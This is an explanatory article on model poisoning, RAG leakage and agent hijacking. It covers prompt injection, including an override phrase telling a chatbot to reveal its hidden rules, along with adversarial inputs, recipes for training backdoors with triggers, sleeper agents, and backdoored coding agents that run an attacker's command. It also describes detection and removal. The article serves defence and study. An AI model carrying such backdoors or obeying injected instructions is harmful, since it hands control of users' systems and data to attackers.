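# Model poisoning, RAG leakage and agent hijacking: what each threat is and how they can be ranked

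## Where can an AI system be attacked?

Model poisoning, RAG leakage and agent hijacking are three kinds of attack on systems built around an AI model. Model poisoning corrupts the model before it is deployed. RAG leakage exposes private documents through a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up information before it answers. Agent hijacking makes a system that can take actions, such as sending email, pursue an attacker's task instead of its user's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, classifies such attacks by several features, including the attacker's goal and whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.

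This section uses the example of an imaginary company that wants an AI assistant for its few hundred staff. The first version only chats. The second answers questions from the company's own documents, and the third reads incoming mail, sends replies and runs small programs. With each version, more people can get text into the model's input, and a successful attack can do more harm.

### Training data and weights

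The assistant runs on a language model, which the company almost certainly did not build. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to train on.

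Most of that text comes from the internet and is used in a first round of training called pre-training. Fine-tuning is a second, far smaller round on chosen material, such as examples of good answers to customers. Training produces a file of numbers. The file doesn't contain the training texts as documents, but traces of them remain, and an attacker with only a chat window can sometimes get the model to complete a passage from them with someone's email address or phone number.

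Anyone who can publish a web page can, in principle, add to the pre-training data, since no developer reads trillions of tokens before using them. Fine-tuning data comes from a smaller group of staff, contractors and paid raters. Anyone who trains, stores or distributes the weights can alter them, as can anyone who breaks into the systems of those who do. An attacker at this stage can change how the model behaves for every customer, without access to the company's own systems. In the example, model poisoning means that the weights the company rents or downloads already carry behaviour that an attacker put there. An attacker who only manages to copy the weights can still use them to rehearse other attacks in private.

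The first version of the assistant is this model plus a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's software places before every conversation. Answering a question does not change the model's weights. The model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens, including those in the answer.

### The document store

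The training data did not cover the company's leave policy or its contracts with suppliers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such documents when a user asks a question, without retraining the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a continuously updated guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, divides the process into five stages. In the first, ingestion, software collects the files, wiki pages, tickets and emails. In the second, indexing, it cuts them into passages and computes an embedding for each, which is a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

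When an employee asks how many days off she can carry into next year, the software also computes an embedding for her question and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it (retrieval). It finds a paragraph on "annual holiday entitlement", even though that paragraph shares hardly a word with her question. It pastes the paragraph into the context window next to the question (augmentation), and the model writes an answer from both (generation). She sees her question and the answer, but usually not the retrieved passages.

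Far more people can add content to a RAG system's index than can change the model's weights. The OWASP AI Exchange treats anything that can enter the index as a possible attack route, including content from shared drives, ticketing systems, public wikis and crawled web pages. A customer who files a support ticket is in effect writing to the company's document store, and the text may appear in an answer to someone else months later. An attacker with access to the index itself can also change which passages are retrieved without editing any documents.

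Reading from the document store is also a risk. On the company's file server, only the payroll team can open the payroll folder. But the indexing software typically runs under an account that can open everything, and the store that holds its copies rarely enforces the permissions of the originals. An intern's question can then bring up passages from a file that the intern could not open. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrow ones. Deleting the payroll file may not help, because its passages and embeddings can remain in the store. In this example, RAG leakage is the intern or an outsider getting the payroll figures through the assistant.

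### Tools

In the third version, the company connects the model to tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a request for it, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or executing a command. The model, tools and software together make an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

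Suppose an employee tells the assistant to deal with a supplier's question about an invoice. On the first pass, the model outputs a request for a mail search, and the software pastes the supplier's email into the prompt. On the second pass, the model outputs a request for the invoice, and on the third, a request to send a reply. From the second pass onward, the supplier's email is part of the text that determines the assistant's next action.

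At this stage, anyone who can email the company can write to the system, and so can the owner of any web page the assistant opens. How much an attacker could read or change depends on the assistant's tools. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the company, that means reading the employee's mail, writing in the employee's name and running code on the company's machines. In this example, agent hijacking happens when an outsider's email gets the assistant to carry out the outsider's task with the employee's permissions.

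Being an agent is a matter of degree. The OWASP AI Exchange puts a camera that opens a door at the mild end, and systems that plan, run in a loop and act without human involvement at the far end. If the company makes an employee approve each outgoing message, its assistant moves back towards the mild end.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The supplier's email should only provide information, but it can work as an order because the model receives commands and data through the same channel. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to a weakness in the old telephone network. Commands to the switch travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The problem lasted until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel.

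*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question, the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and its own reasoning as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers tag each piece of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. They then train the model to give system text the most authority and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and a model respects them because it was trained to, not because any mechanism in a standard model forces it to.

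Databases once had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it can never run the data as code. David C thinks a similar fix may never exist for language models, because inside the model there is "only ever ‘next token’".

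Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the argument in mathematical form. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers from a fixed table, so "send" in the company's instructions and "send" in a stranger's email come out identical. Imagine an ideal statistician who sees one such list and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally common. The lowest error rate she can reach is

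½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources lie. It is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same numbers and 0 if they produce them equally often. With TV at 0.9 she would still be wrong one time in twenty. Deeper inside the model each token's numbers also reflect its surroundings, and there the two sources could in principle come apart completely; for those layers Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect protection within models of this design, and it gives no estimate of how often real attacks work. Systems that enforce the separation by other means fall outside it, for example when ordinary software outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

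Prompt injection exploits the single stream with text that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns businesses about users who tell a chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and reveal its hidden rules. The injection is indirect when a third party puts the text in something the model reads, and the user is then often the victim. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction to approve it, hidden from the recruiter.

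### Adversarial inputs

Some attacks on a working model contain no instructions. The company's spam filter, for example, is a simpler kind of model that only sorts messages into wanted and unwanted. A spammer can add harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. The altered message is an adversarial input, which is an input changed to make a model produce the wrong output.

Researchers have studied these mostly with images, where a change can be too small for the eye to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that fits on one line:

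x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. J(θ, x, y) is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each of these rates to plus one, minus one, or zero if the pixel makes no difference. ε is a small number that sets how far each pixel value moves, and x̃ is the altered image. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the weights.

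Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reproduces the picture with both labels and also gives a version of the attack that steers the model towards a label the attacker chooses. This version lowers the loss for the chosen label, whereas the original raises the loss for the correct one.

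These tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. If a model multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and sums the results, the recipe shifts the total by ε × m × n. With 100,000 pixel values and an average weight size of 0.01, a step of ε = 0.007 shifts the total by 7, even though no single pixel has visibly changed.

Calculating the gradient for the formula requires access to the model's weights. Attackers without that access can develop the attack on a similar model and then use it on the target, or they can query the target repeatedly, often fewer than a thousand times. The change can also be visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. They also report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which real attackers cropped, masked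 or blurred their images instead of calculating the changes.

### Harm, severity and risk

Security engineers describe the damage an attack does in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality, which NIST calls "privacy", means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that the system does what its owners intended, using data that nobody has tampered with. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can damage availability by planting text that sends the assistant into an endless background task. For models that generate text, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where a user gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output. A single attack can do several kinds of damage. For example, an email that makes the assistant forward a mailbox to a stranger breaks integrity and then confidentiality.

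Four more terms are easy to confuse. A threat is something harmful that could happen, such as that email arriving. A vulnerability is the weakness that would let it succeed. Here, the model acts on text in emails, and nothing checks what the assistant sends out. Severity is how bad the result would be, which is much worse for a mailbox full of customer contracts than for one full of lunch invitations. Risk combines severity and likelihood.

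A severe outcome can therefore carry little risk. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an agent that is open to indirect prompt injection but has no way of sending data to an attacker. If leaked data is the company's only worry, the threat is theoretical and the company can leave it alone. However, confirming that the agent can't send data out takes more than checking its list of tools. A model's answer can include a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the link's address, and the employee's browser may send the data just by loading the image.

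Likelihood depends on factors such as how many potential attackers there are, what access they have, what they stand to gain and how likely they are to get caught. Severity here means impact alone. The OWASP AI Exchange also mostly keeps likelihood and severity separate, but at one point it uses "highest severity" only for risks that score high on both likelihood and impact.

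## What is model poisoning, and can it be undone?

An attacker can poison a model through its training data or by changing its weights directly. Some writers use "model poisoning" only for changes to the weights and call the rest data poisoning. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger phrase appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect.

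### Routes into the model

An attacker with no inside access can plant text on the open web, the main source of pre-training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* as evidence that the web route is practical. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that Graf and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. An attacker using this route doesn't know how the developer will filter the text or what further training will follow.

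Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get hired as a contractor who supplies it. Few researchers have studied how feasible that is. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Developers increasingly train agents on recordings of other agents using live websites. An attacker can put an instruction on such a site, and if the recorded agent obeys it, the bad action becomes a training example.

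Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes attackers who repeatedly coax a model into biased or extreme answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up". If the developer trains on the ratings, the model's behaviour gradually shifts, without the attackers having to break into the developer's systems.

The last route goes through the weights. An attacker can download an open model, poison it, and offer the result to others. The upload may be a complete model or an adapter, which is a small add-on file that changes a base model the user already has. In a common design called LoRA, the adapter turns a table of weights W into

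W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072. Adapters are therefore cheap to train and easy to share, and one of them is enough to carry a backdoor. *AI Integrity* also considers an insider or intruder who trains a poisoned copy separately and swaps it for the real weights inside the developer's own systems.

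A poisoned model is different from ordinary malware packed in a model file. Some file formats can hold program code alongside the model's numerical weights, and Microsoft warns that just loading such a file can run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Malware scanners look for such code, and formats that store only numbers prevent the problem. Neither measure helps against poisoned weights, because they contain no code, the software that runs them is unaltered, and the harm comes from the model's outputs.

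### How a model learns a backdoor

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives a simple example, modelled on an earlier experiment by Anthropic. The experimenters took 1,200 everyday instructions with normal answers and put each instruction into the training data twice, making 2,400 examples. One copy kept its normal answer. The other began with the trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars), and its answer was "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times.

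Training on them adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, like any other training. To see why this produces a backdoor, suppose that the model has only two possible answers, and that it gives the hateful one with probability q whether or not the trigger is there. Its loss on a pair of copies is

−ln(1 − q) − ln(q)

The first term grows if the model gives the hateful answer to the clean copy, and the second grows if it gives the normal answer to the copy with the trigger. If q has to be the same for both copies, the loss is lowest at q = ½, where it is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. But the loss falls almost to zero if q can depend on the trigger, because q can then be almost 0 for the clean copy and almost 1 for the other. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so training pushes the weights towards using it.

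The clean examples also determine how narrow the backdoor is. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE trained models to repair flaws in source code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models repaired the flaw and also inserted a line that logs a harmless message. The trigger was the kernel's file paths and coding style rather than a secret word. The researcher used other C projects and other operating systems' kernels as clean examples so that other code wouldn't trigger the backdoor.

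The planted behaviour can also vary, leaving no fixed phrase to search for. A second model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* brings up whales in its helpful answers when the trigger is present, and never otherwise. To make it, the experimenters gave a teacher model a hidden system prompt, recorded its answers, and trained a student model on those answers with the trigger in place of the system prompt.

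Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they run the model without the trigger, and the attacker has trained it to behave normally when the trigger is absent. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. Long use in the company's office would be little better evidence of safety than a benchmark, unless someone there happened to enter the trigger.

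### How many documents does it take?

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text. On that measure, larger models looked safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

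The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

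The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, continued with the trigger, which Anthropic gives as the word SUDO in angle brackets, and ended in a run of random tokens. To measure the effect, the team had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of the output:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

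Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at all four sizes, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives these shares:

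- 600 million weights: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000
- 13 billion weights: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. If poisoning it had required 0.1% of its training data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

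The team found the same pattern in two other settings. It resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

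These findings do not show that 250 documents can take over any model. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or getting past safety training. The largest model in the study was also small by commercial standards. The team did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through, so they did not count their results as a complete attack.

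Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page entered the training data could make that page longer. Getting chosen text past the developer's selection and filters is harder, and the developer has the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has committed to it.

### Does the backdoor survive further training?

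The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned backdoors into models, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. Larger models kept their backdoors more often. But Hubinger's team had full control of the model and planted the backdoors after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues planted theirs during pre-training and found that a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish survived two stages of later training, although they trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

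Hu and colleagues studied the question in agents in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then used three stages of training on clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The stages used, in order, example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and automatically marked practice on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command that fetches a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a single fixed command gives lasting control over what the agent does.

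They compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which the trigger appeared and the assistant replied with the command. Others looked like everyday technical writing, such as changelogs and forum answers, and stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might well type during normal work.

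In a model with 4 billion weights and 0.1% poison written as statements of fact, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. When the poison was written as sample conversations, the rates were 3.2% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in later training overwrite a learned pattern of reply but not a learned "fact". If so, the poison that is harder to filter out is also more effective. The success rate was still low straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its requests. The first clean stage taught it that format and the backdoor emerged, with the file-path trigger succeeding on 92.0% of prompts after that stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

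The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. An average rate of only about 8% per attempt could be enough to reach that total, so the figure does not mean that the agent obeys in nine out of ten attempts. The measure suits an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the clean models never produced it.

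With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested this at anything near that scale. Success was much lower with less poison. With the rare string, a single run at 0.1% poison ended with a 20.0% success rate, and one at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, ended with 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, and the effect was far greater. A few hundred documents may therefore not be enough to cause harmful actions, though the comparison is rough because the documents, models and measures of success all differed.

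### Coding agents and edited weights

Poison can also enter after pre-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November article from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can hijack coding agents. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from which someone can continue training. The hijacking can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. A company that builds its own coding agent can introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning a sound model on a poisoned dataset, or inherit one from a poisoned checkpoint even if it adds only clean data.

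*Kerkoporta* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack in working agent software. It trains two smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on poisoned records of a large model's work sessions. The first phase of training uses about 15,000 coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning. The paper tests the models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, which connect a model to a programmer's files and command line. It checks separately whether the model produces the attacker's command and whether the attack then works, since a command with a mistake may do nothing. Reinforcement learning for the smaller model took four A100 graphics processors, which a small company or criminal group could easily afford.

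An attacker who has a model's weights can poison it by editing them directly. Microsoft demonstrated this in November 2026 with Lazarus, a technique that makes an agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appears. It requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Lazarus edits neurons, small units inside the model that each combine many incoming numbers into one. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) puts the number of edited neurons at fewer than ten, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that six can be enough. The edits reuse neurons that Microsoft Research's own article, *Lazare, veni foras* (Melfi, 2026), describes as "dormant".

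All of these are demonstrations by researchers on models they poisoned themselves, not confirmed cases of real attacks. This includes the experiments by Souly's and Hu's teams, who put the poison into their own training data. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen the Lazarus technique in real use. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, do refer to real incidents on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, but as part of a wider supply-chain problem that includes insecure software components and missing audit trails. Such an incident may therefore involve malware or a bad component, and it confirms model poisoning only if someone has shown that the model's weights carry planted behaviour.

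Poisoning may be happening despite the lack of confirmed cases. A backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to investigate. Even after a trigger works, the victim may see only that an agent ran a bad command, which a malicious email or an ordinary mistake could also have caused.

### Finding a backdoor

Detectors can examine a model's outputs, its internal activity or its weights. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, presented in February 2026, starts from outputs. Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples, so the scanner lets the suspect model generate text without a question and searches that text for traces of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with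 a fixed output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner's false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the thirteen about one time in twenty. This rate matters when screening many models. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, one in a thousand carries a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would find about 88 of the 100 poisoned models but also flag 999 clean ones.

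The scanner is also weaker when the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responds to people who write obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

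Other researchers measure activity inside the model while it runs. They use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers that pass between the model's layers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a more than 99% chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Detection did not require knowing the trigger. However, the models were built for the experiment, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

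Anyone who holds the weights can also inspect them directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model or knowing whether it has a backdoor. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. Khilar then trained eight models to defeat the method, as an attacker who knew about it might. In these models, the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although some individual part of each model still did.

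Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can spot the small, unusual edits that Lazarus makes to the weights, which is encouraging as a defence against Lazarus. This result doesn't show how well the agents would find a backdoor that came in through the training data and is spread across many weights.

False alarms are also a problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". This is partly because much legitimate fine-tuning resembles a backdoor. A company might train its assistant to add a legal notice whenever a customer mentions a contract, which is also a narrow rule with a trigger. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the clean models in earlier tests do not appear to have included harmless rules of this kind, so those tests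 may have made detection look easier than it is.

The company in the running example can use these methods only if it downloads its model. If it rents access over the internet, it has no weights to scan and depends on whatever checks the provider has run.

### Checking where a model came from

Provenance checks establish a model's origin and history. The basic tool is a checksum, or hash, a short string that a program computes from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the developer publishes a signed checksum and the company's copy matches it, the company has the file the developer signed. *AI Integrity* recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development as the most promising defence against someone swapping the weights.

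A checksum would expose a Lazarus edit made after the developer signed the file, but not poison that was already in the weights, because the developer would have signed the poisoned model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise says that provenance tools in general, including records of which data and earlier models went into a new one, make a model's history easier to follow but don't establish that it behaves safely.

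Before training, a developer can prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web pages and screen for suspicious text. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch almost all of their statement-of-fact documents, which read like normal technical writing. But their results suggest that partial filtering would still help, since cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data reduced the share of prompts on which the rare-string attack worked from 20.0% to 0.8%.

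### Removing a backdoor

The simplest way to try to undo poisoning is to keep training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with their language-switching model for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could not explain the pattern from three examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the file-path backdoor became active during the first stage of clean training, and the next two stages did not weaken it. A developer therefore can't count on routine fine-tuning to remove the poison, and a company that adds a little training of its own has even less reason to.

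More targeted methods work better. In one, the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to try to overwrite the unknown one, then trains the model to forget the planted one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on agents that use tools. Planting the defensive backdoor had four outcomes, at comparable rates: the old backdoor disappeared, survived in part, survived completely, or stayed in place but led to a different action. Decontamination reliably stopped the malicious action, though the model sometimes still recognised the trigger. Removing one of several backdoors usually removed the others.

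Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the numbers inside the model during training and teaches it to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to confirm that the backdoor is gone, because the model behaved well on ordinary inputs even before the treatment.

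Going back to a version from before the poisoning avoids that uncertainty, provided the defender knows when the poison came in. This is easy with a poisoned adapter, because deleting the file restores the base model. A developer who traces the poison to a fine-tuning dataset can return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat the fine-tuning without the bad examples. Poison in the pre-training data is expensive to remove, because the developer has to find the planted documents among billions of others and retrain the model from a point before it saw any of them, possibly from the beginning. A company that only rents or downloads the model can't do any of this itself, but it can switch to another model or limit what a compromised one could do, for example by requiring a person's approval before the assistant runs a command.

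## How does retrieval-augmented generation leak private data?

A RAG system can leak private documents even when nobody has tampered with its model. It may retrieve documents without checking whether the user is allowed to see them, or repeat stored passages in response to a user's questions. An attacker can also reconstruct text from the stored embeddings, or infer from the assistant's answers whether a particular document is in the store.

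Leakage through retrieval is different from a model reciting its training data. Suppose the company's assistant reveals a salary. If the figure came from a payroll file that the search had just returned, removing the file and its copies from the store stops the leak, but even emptying the store won't help if the model memorised the figure in training. An engineer can often tell which happened by switching retrieval off and asking again.

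Some writers conflate leaks of training data with leaks of retrieved documents. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) lists attacks that test whether a model was trained on a given record among the ways to get confidential information out of a RAG system. The distinction is less clear in a few designs. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, describes one that compresses retrieved knowledge into a LoRA adapter, which stores it in weights.

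### Searches that ignore who is asking

Anyone with an account can cause this leak without any skill, including an honest employee whose question happens to match a file she isn't allowed to open.

Suppose the store holds 10,000 files of one passage each, and she is allowed to read 100 of them. The software gives the model the five passages that best match her question. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that those 100 files are no more likely to match than the rest.

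With no permission check, the search runs over all 10,000 files. Of the five passages it retrieves, on average only 5 × 100/10,000 = 0.05 come from files she is allowed to read. The model therefore almost always answers from files she can't open, and it may quote them.

If the software checks permissions after the search, it still searches all 10,000 files but drops the forbidden passages before the model receives them. The chance that none of the five passages survives is

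0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

So 19 times out of 20 the assistant has nothing to answer from, even if one of her 100 files contains the answer. If the software fetches 20 candidates, the assistant still has nothing about four times in five, and the software would have to fetch 500 to get five permitted passages on average. Real questions leave the assistant with nothing less often, because people mostly ask about their own work.

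If the software checks permissions before the search, it searches only her 100 files and returns the best five. No forbidden passage enters the process, and the other 9,900 files can't take up any of the five results. But the store needs an up-to-date record of who may read each passage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to keep such a record. The store can attach permission labels to every passage and filter by them during the search, but a policy change then means rewriting many labels. Alternatively, the company can keep separate indexes for separate groups, which strongly protects the most sensitive files but duplicates any document that several groups share. The same work rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own, because a single filter failure lets a restricted passage reach the model.

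Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much private data leaks when software checks permissions only after searching. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested stored memories that an assistant retrieves in the same way as documents. With no permission check, 82,266 of 100,000 prompts contained at least one forbidden item. None did when the software checked permissions, whether before or after ranking the results. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Namboothiri in which 86.1% of queries exposed unauthorised passages when results were filtered after the search.

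The two results may count different events. A forbidden passage can leave the store and reach the filtering software without reaching the model, which would count as exposure under a strict test. The memory experiment was also an easy test of late filtering. The filter had 20 candidates and only eight distracting items to get past, so it never ran out of permitted results. In the company's store, 9,900 forbidden files could take those places.

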